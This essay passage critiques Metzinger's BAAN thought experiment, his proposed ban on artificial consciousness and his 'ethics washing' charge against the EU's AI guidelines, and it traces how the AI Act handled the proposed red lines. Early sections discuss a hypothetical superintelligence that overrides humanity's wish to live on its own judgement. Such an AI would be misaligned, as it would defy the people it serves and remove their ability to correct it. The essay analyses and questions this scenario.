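Removing a bias could correct the figure of 40 units of suffering. If the machine discovered ten more units that the person had overlooked, the life would still be worth +10 at equal weights, but it would turn negative if suffering counted more than 1.2 times as much as joy. If preventing suffering had absolute priority, so that no amount of joy could make up for any pain, a life with 99 units of joy and one of suffering would also be judged negative. The verdict therefore depends on a value judgement as well as on the facts, and Metzinger leaves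 open whether his machine would give suffering absolute or only relative priority.

Metzinger offers three reasons for giving suffering more weight. Suffering involves an urgent need for change, which happiness lacks. It comes with a feeling of losing control and of the self falling apart. And most people think it more urgent to help someone who is suffering than to make a happy person happier. These are good reasons to help the sufferer first, but they don't show that a life with more joy than suffering is worse than no life at all. The machine in the story discovers that suffering has priority, whereas in *Suffering* Metzinger introduces the same claim as an "unargued background assumption", for reasons of space.

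Psychology supports him less than one might expect. Many psychologists accept that "bad is stronger than good", meaning that negative events affect people more than positive ones. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias* (2018) argues that this hypothesis is too ill-formed to be confirmed or refuted, and that other factors, such as how momentous or unexpected the events were, may explain many of the findings. This criticism doesn't affect the moral intuition about helping sufferers first, but it weakens any claim that science has found the asymmetry.

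Metzinger also suggests, following the Swiss philosopher Bruno Contestabile, that people would give suffering more weight if the will to survive did not distort their perception. This assumes that suffering has a correct weight for people to perceive, but without moral facts it has none. Metzinger can then only mean the weight that people's values would imply if those values were consistent. The wish to live is one of those values, so the machine needs a reason to discard it and keep the priority of suffering.

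The evolutionary origin of the wish to live can't be a reason to give it less weight than suffering. Metzinger describes suffering as an extremely efficient invention of evolution, which drives organisms forward by making them want to escape their present state. The urgency of suffering, on which he bases its priority, is therefore as much a product of natural selection as the wish to live. If that origin discredits one, it discredits the other. He could answer that pain is bad in itself, as anyone in pain can tell, while the wish to live is only a preference about the future. That is a serious reply, but joy feels good just as directly, so it doesn't establish which of the two should count for more.

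### Who decides what the machine means by ethics?

Lukas Gloor wrote *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment* for the blog of a research group that looks for ways to reduce suffering. He sees "substantial merit" in the concept of existence bias and many reasons to put suffering first. But he objects to the first step, because he suspects there is no uniquely correct way to teach a machine ethics, so the result depends on what its builders take "ethics" to mean.

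Builders could tell the machine to infer people's values from their choices, for instance. People overwhelmingly choose to go on living, so the machine would record a strong preference for life and never find a bias. Builders could instead tell it to work out what people would want if they were better informed and more consistent. Then it might find a bias, but there are many ways to resolve the conflicts within a person's mind, and each could lead to a different answer. Gloor also thinks a machine that looks only at joy and suffering misses people's life goals and what gives their lives meaning.

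Gloor takes the central question of the thought experiment to be whether people would give a machine instructions that allow it to reach such a conclusion, or would rule that conclusion out from the start. Ruling it out protects them from a machine that has misread their values, but also from one that has found a real mistake. This seems to expose the weak point in Metzinger's set-up, because calling the machine benevolent and wise hides the decision that determines what it will conclude.

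Metzinger later described a milder version of the same conflict. In *Geist aus der Flasche* (2021), an interview with the German academic magazine Forschung & Lehre, he suggests that AI could advise governments on global changes in behaviour, with humans setting the norms. He expects its answers to be "absolut nicht mehrheitsfähig" (quite incapable of winning a majority). People would probably have to become vegans, give away everything above the subsistence minimum and live for a time as if in a monastery. Its advice might also raise the question of why experts don't have more votes than other people, or why people over 80 have a full vote and those under 18 have none.

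Leaving the norms to humans partly answers Gloor's objection. But when a majority rejects the machine's advice, somebody still has to decide whether the voters are failing to live up to their own norms or the machine has misunderstood them, and the advice's unpopularity isn't evidence for either.

### Changing minds instead of ending lives

Metzinger concedes that the second step may be false, or that people could make it false. Meditation, new drugs or neurotechnology might give human lives a positive balance. The superintelligence might also redesign human brains, or lead people to a selfless awareness beyond pleasure and pain. He calls this "Scenario 2". Gloor prefers it because people with very different values could support it, while hardly anyone would support universal anti-natalism. But Metzinger thinks humans would probably go to war over Scenario 2 too, and that wild animals would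 go on suffering even if all 7.3 billion people became "vegan Buddhas".

Metzinger's own theory of suffering offers alternatives to ending all sentient life. In *Suffering* he names four conditions that a being must meet to suffer. It must be conscious, have a conscious self-model, and have some states that feel bad. It must also be unable to recognise the self-model as a model, so that it can't distance itself from the pain as a mere representation. If any one of these conditions is missing, the being doesn't suffer. He derives six options for ending suffering, and ending sentient life is only the first. The others include a mind without preferences, which can't be frustrated, and a mind that still registers frustrated wishes but no longer experiences them as its own.

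So even a machine that cared only about reducing suffering would not have to choose non-existence. Before choosing it, the machine would have to show that the alternatives were impossible or worse, and this part of the argument is missing from the story.

### The proposed ban on artificial consciousness

Metzinger observes that many people who dislike anti-natalism for humans find it reasonable for machines. He asks readers to imagine sitting on an ethics committee that decides which experiences the first conscious machines may have. The committee knows that these machines will inevitably suffer to some extent. Many people would then rather not create them.

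In *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger turns this reaction into a political demand for a global moratorium until 2050 on synthetic phenomenology, the creation of conscious experience in machines. The moratorium would ban all research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. He argues that nobody should risk adding to the suffering in the universe without very good reasons. Conscious machines might add to it on an enormous scale, because software can be copied, and the result might be irreversible. Nobody can calculate this risk, because science has no accepted theory of consciousness and no theory of suffering that applies to machines as well as animals. He concludes that taking the risk is unethical. He also wants funding for research that would reduce this ignorance, after which governments could lift the ban early or extend it.

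This is an argument from ignorance, but it differs from the fallacy Metzinger criticises in religious believers. He infers a duty to be careful from the lack of proof that machines won't suffer, rather than inferring that they will. In Sentience Institute's interview *Thomas Metzinger on a moratorium on artificial sentience development* (2022), he repeats that "we should always err on the side of caution". The principle is reasonable, but it leaves open how much caution is enough. A risk that nobody can calculate might be tiny, and a ban would prevent happy machine lives as well as miserable ones. Metzinger can discount the loss of happy lives because he again assumes that reducing suffering has priority.

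*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) calls the argument unsound as it stands and says Metzinger makes a category error common in debates about AI. It also says he argues that conscious artefacts would cause an explosion of "human-like suffering". That overstates his position, since he says only that they might, and that their suffering could be so alien that humans would not notice it.

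The four conditions also suggest how engineers might build a conscious machine that cannot suffer. Metzinger proposes one that identifies only with awareness, not with a self that things can go badly for. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) raises doubts about whether a system could regulate its behaviour as well without suffering as organisms do with it. If those doubts are justified, companies would have a motive to create suffering. Metzinger fears this because a machine that badly wants to escape its present state may learn faster.

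Metzinger doesn't trust politicians or companies to deal with the problem, so he places most of the responsibility on researchers. After the Commission's expert group dropped long-term risks from its guidelines, he wrote that it would be "intellectually dishonest, and therefore unethical" for scientists to assume that the EU or large AI companies could handle such questions.

*Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a 2026 review of recent books by Jonathan Birch, Jeff Sebo and Webb Keane, calls the claim that AI systems will soon match or surpass humans in conscious practical deliberation "not unreasonable as a scientific prediction". According to the review, all three books argue that many animals and artificial entities will or might deserve much more moral consideration. If such systems are near, the meaning of "knowingly" in Metzinger's ban matters a great deal. The ban could cover only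 the few laboratories that set out to study machine consciousness, or it could cover every developer who has heard that an advanced system might be conscious, which would include most of the AI industry.

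## Why did Metzinger call the EU's AI guidelines ethics washing, and was the charge fair?

Metzinger tried to bring machine consciousness and other long-term risks into EU policy as a member of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. The Commission set up the group in 2018 to write ethics guidelines and then recommendations on policy and investment. It presented the voluntary *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019. Metzinger had helped write them but immediately attacked them in a newspaper as "ethics washing".

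### What happened in the expert group

March 2019 slides hosted by the European Parliament list 52 group members, of whom 23 came from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Metzinger, who represented the European University Association, complained that only four were philosophers. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, count 26 industry representatives, half the group, once trade associations are included. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, told them that the software company SAP in effect had three seats: one held by its own AI expert, one by the trade association Digitaleurope, and one by the group's chair, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

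Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, initially had the job of drafting red lines, meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out without exception. They held several workshops and proposed four:

- research on autonomous weapons
- citizen scoring of the kind associated with China
- automated identification of people by their faces
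- AI systems that operate in disguise

According to Metzinger, industry members then pressed to remove the term "red lines" from the whole document, and the word "non-negotiable" disappeared too. Pachl also said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, had made sure "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

Two members therefore agree on who wanted the change, but both favoured stricter rules, and no industry member gives a different version in the article. Industry was not a single bloc, since Bergmann himself worked for a company. The group also had little time. Its public consultation closed on 1 February 2019, and it aimed to agree on the chapters and deliver the text by 20 March. With so little time, 52 people are likely to drop whatever a determined minority rejects. Industry pressure is a credible explanation for the missing red lines, but it doesn't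 show that anyone planned to delay legislation.

Metzinger also overstates the result when he says that the document no longer contains any non-negotiable principles. The published guidelines describe human dignity as absolute, and he acknowledges in his own slides that some situations may allow no ethically acceptable trade-off. The guidelines also still discuss all four uses, under the heading "critical concerns". But developers have to decide for themselves when a concern is serious enough to stop a project, whereas a red line would have ruled the project out from the start.

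Metzinger and others had also written a section on long-term risks from systems that might become independent or develop consciousness or a morality of their own. He conceded that such scenarios were very unlikely but thought the EU should not ignore them. Klöver and Fanta report that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the section stayed. Their article includes no reply from either of them. In a 2016 essay for the magazine Aeon, Floridi had called truly intelligent machines logically possible but utterly implausible. The group cut the section and noted in a footnote that some members took these risks seriously and many others found them unrealistic.

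According to Klöver and Fanta, two of the best-known ethicists in the group led the opposition, so this dispute was not one of industry against ethics. The two had an ordinary scholarly reason to object if they thought speculation would discredit the rest of the document.

### What the term means

On the slides, Metzinger defines ethics washing as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid, deter or replace regulation. Wagner (2018) had already used the term in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, crediting Chris Marsden, who spoke at a conference in Cambridge on 29 May 2018.

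Wagner was already worried about the Commission's plan to base its ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He asked why it didn't simply call for those rights to be enforced in digital technology. People can go to court over a fundamental right, but if it reappears as an ethical principle in a voluntary document, they can only hope that companies respect it. Wagner called the results "potential fundamental rights". He didn't reject ethics, but he wanted ethical frameworks to come with independent oversight, explanations of their decisions, and a statement of what happens when they conflict with the law.

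Ethics washing, as Metzinger defines it, is hard to prove because it requires a purpose. Somebody must have promoted the ethics debate in order to hold off regulation, whereas a weak code of ethics may simply be a bad compromise. The definition also doesn't specify whose purpose counts. The Commission convened the group, companies filled many of its seats, and academics such as Metzinger wrote parts of the text, all for different reasons.

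### Three charges in the 2019 article

Metzinger, in *Ethics washing made in Europe*, an article for the Berlin newspaper Der Tagesspiegel, made several accusations that are easy to run together.

Metzinger writes that industry cultivates ethical debates "to buy time", distract the public and at least delay effective regulation. Haggstrom (2019) quotes this passage with approval in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, but he had helped Metzinger draft material that the group left out, so he is not a neutral witness. The best evidence comes from Klöver and Fanta, who report that the group's discussion of laws stopped in November 2018 amid fears that the ethics guidelines would not be ready in time. Work on ethics therefore did hold up work on law for some months. The delay suited companies opposed to regulation, but this doesn't show that they arranged it.

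Metzinger also calls the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He describes it as a marketing story that industry invented for its future customers.

His remaining charge, excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, is that the guidelines "pretend to know things that nobody really knows". This almost repeats his 2013 definition of intellectual honesty, which rules out pretending to know what nobody can know. The other two charges are further from that definition. A company that stages a debate to buy time is deceiving other people, and it may know exactly what it is doing. Misusing the word "trustworthy" may be only a conceptual mistake.

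Metzinger's main example of false knowledge is explainability, the problem of making an AI system's decisions understandable to the people they affect. The guidelines call for explanations when a system has a major effect on someone's life, for instance by refusing them a loan. Researchers had no general method for producing such explanations, and on his slides Metzinger says the group glossed over this gap with words like "traceability" and "auditability". The criticism is fair if the group presented an audit trail as an explanation. A log can show which data a bank's system used and when, without showing why it turned the applicant down. But the group could ask for explanations without claiming to know how to produce them. Sabine Köszegi, a professor at the Vienna University of Technology, said the group's work had made clear that the problem needed more research.

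The footnote on long-term risks openly reports a disagreement, so it is a poor example of pretended knowledge. If it falls short of Metzinger's ideal, that is because it avoids an unwelcome question.

In the same article he calls the guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud" and also the best in the world on the subject. He describes their legal basis in European values as excellent and their abstract principles as at least acceptable. These views are consistent, because the guidelines can be better than anything in China or the United States and still be too weak. But "ethics washing" is a misleading label for the whole text, since he accepted much of it.

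### The fig leaf and the call to be honest

In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper on AI regulation. Two months later, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology who also belonged to the group, responded in Tagesspiegel Background with *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*. They complained that the Commission had neither waited for the group's final results nor sent its members a copy of the White Paper, and concluded that the few ethicists among the group's 52 members had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

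In 2019 Metzinger had mainly accused companies of using ethics to avoid legislation, but he and Coeckelbergh now accused the Commission of removing ethics from the law it was preparing. They praised its plan to check AI products before they go on sale as the strongest proposal in the document, but objected that the checks covered only sectors labelled "high-risk", since software built for a low-risk purpose can easily end up being used for a dangerous one. They also regretted that the Commission had ignored the group's proposal for 720 professorships in AI ethics, and that it said nothing about autonomous weapons, although the European Parliament had voted 566 to 47 in 2018 to call for negotiations on a ban.

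They repeated that trustworthiness doesn't properly apply to technology, but they called the Commission's continued emphasis on it "ethically laudable", which is much milder than "conceptual nonsense".

Metzinger was more pessimistic in his 2021 interview with Forschung & Lehre. He said that large companies wanted only voluntary commitments, staged pseudo-debates to buy time, and threatened to leave Europe if it regulated them. He also said that Huawei, Google and others were making friendly offers to philosophers because they wanted to use them for ethics washing. He accepted that industry had one good argument, that high standards might drive research to countries with low ones. He also thought academic philosophy might have been too slow to respond.

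When the interviewer asked what vision could counter all this, Metzinger answered "Ehrlich sein" (be honest). He then talked about societies driven by greed and envy, which have known for decades that their model of economic growth is unsustainable. As in his essay on honesty, he was asking people to face an unpleasant truth, but he didn't connect this to the guidelines' claims about AI. He also called the companies' fear of regulation "ganz rational" (quite rational), which suggests he didn't think they were fooling themselves.

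### Is "trustworthy AI" nonsense?

In *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, Freiman (2022) explains the philosophical background to Metzinger's objection. Many philosophers distinguish trust from reliance. A driver relies on her brakes and is disappointed if they fail, but a friend who breaks a promise to her has betrayed her. On this view, trust depends on something like goodwill or a commitment, which brakes lack. Several ethicists have applied the distinction to AI, including Mark Ryan, who proposes the term "reliable AI" instead of "trustworthy AI".

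The choice of word can have practical consequences. If people regard an AI system as something that can betray them, they may blame the system for a wrong decision and forget the company that sold it. Freiman warns that this could weaken accountability and liability.

Defenders of the term think the philosophical definition is too narrow. Freiman reports that Braun, Bleher and Hummel point to the trust people place in guide dogs, prostheses and institutions, none of which is a human being. Rieder, Simon and Wong take the middle position that trusting an AI system makes sense if "system" includes the people who build and run it. This is close to the expert group's usage, since Ryan reads its guidelines as applying trust to the technology, the people and organisations behind it, and the whole arrangement. The charge of "nonsense" is therefore too strong. *Keep Trusting* describes Metzinger's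 objection more exactly as the claim that trustworthy AI is a category mistake.

Changing the word to "reliable" would not remove his practical worry. A face-recognition system could pass every test of accuracy and robustness and then help a government track its critics more efficiently.

### Ethics bashing

In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti agrees that companies use the language of ethics to justify regulating themselves. But she also criticizes "ethics bashing", her term for how some critics respond by treating all ethics as public relations. She argues that both the companies and these critics reduce moral philosophy to a tool for getting a particular result, and overlook its value as a form of inquiry, including into which laws a society ought to have.

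Her warning applies to some reactions to the guidelines, such as the claim, cited by Freiman, that AI regulation needs "action not philosophical thinking". The warning applies much less to Metzinger, who wanted more ethics in universities and proposed spending 12.5% of the AI investment on it. He also needed ethical argument for the red lines, because someone has to explain why citizen scoring is wrong before a parliament can ban it.

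### The four red lines in EU law

Times Higher Education reports a different reply from Christoph Lütge, who heads an AI ethics centre in Munich founded with $7.5 million from Facebook. After Metzinger attacked the donation, Lütge argued that even if a company's motives are questionable, "what counts for ethics is the outcome". Metzinger's definition depends on motives, so a good outcome can't fully answer his charge. But outcomes are easier to check than motives, and part of his charge was about an outcome, that ethics would replace law.

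Legislation did follow the guidelines. The Commission proposed the AI Act two years later, in April 2021, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its preamble recalls the guidelines and their principles, and *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism* (Flores Moleón, 2026) treats them as part of the basis for the EU's approach. This supports the view that the guidelines were preparation for law, though nobody can say whether the law would have come sooner without them.

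The table compares the four proposed red lines with the Act as it stands in December 2026.

| Proposed red line | Rule in the Act | Main exemptions and limits | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No ban | The Act excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes | Not applicable |
| Citizen scoring | Ban for public bodies and companies | Covers only scores that lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to harm in an unrelated area of life | 2 February 2025 |
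| Facial identification | Ban on live identification by police in public places | Police may search for certain victims, missing people and suspects, and respond to serious threats; searches of recorded footage are high-risk, not banned | 2 February 2025; high-risk rules from 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| AI in disguise | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | No duty where this is obvious, or for some systems used against crime | 2 August 2026 |

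Citizen scoring comes closest to a real red line. In 2021, slides from the Council of the EU listed it among three "absolute" prohibitions. The ban then covered only public authorities, but the final Act extends it to companies. A city that cut someone's housing benefit because of their social media posts would probably break the rule. A bank that used an applicant's repayment history to assess a loan application would not, although such credit-scoring systems count as high-risk.

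The ban on police use of live identification has much larger gaps. *Article 5 prohibited AI practices*, the Act's list of bans, lets police use it to find a suspect if the offence is on a set list and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. They normally need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority. Metzinger and Bergmann wanted a ban that no benefit could override, but this one allows exceptions for benefits judged large enough.

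A duty to disclose achieves most of what a ban on disguised AI would. A company can keep its customer-service chatbot as long as customers know it's AI. Lawmakers have since postponed other parts of the Act, but the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the delay doesn't affect this duty.

Metzinger's proposal on weapons failed completely. In the 2021 interview he called the omission a success for the arms lobby, but he also said some members of the group wanted to leave weapons to national governments. The EU treaties make national security the responsibility of each member state, so the omission has a legal explanation that doesn't involve lobbying. The EU could still have supported an international ban by other means.

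The EU has banned some uses of AI even though the expert group dropped the words "red lines", and the list of bans has grown. According to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the final Act contains more bans than the Commission first considered. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment passed in July 2026, added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. These bans have applied since 2 December 2026, and Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

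The same amendment gave companies more time by delaying the rules for high-risk uses such as police searches of recorded footage to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to August 2028. The official reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Companies can evidently gain time without any debate about ethics, so it is harder to blame the 2019 guidelines for Europe's slow pace.

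Some of the long-term risks have also returned. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most advanced models to assess the risk that humans lose control of them. The code is voluntary. Flores Moleón also warns that the EU's reliance on large technology companies to help run its rules risks regulatory capture, in which the companies gain control over the rules meant to restrain them.
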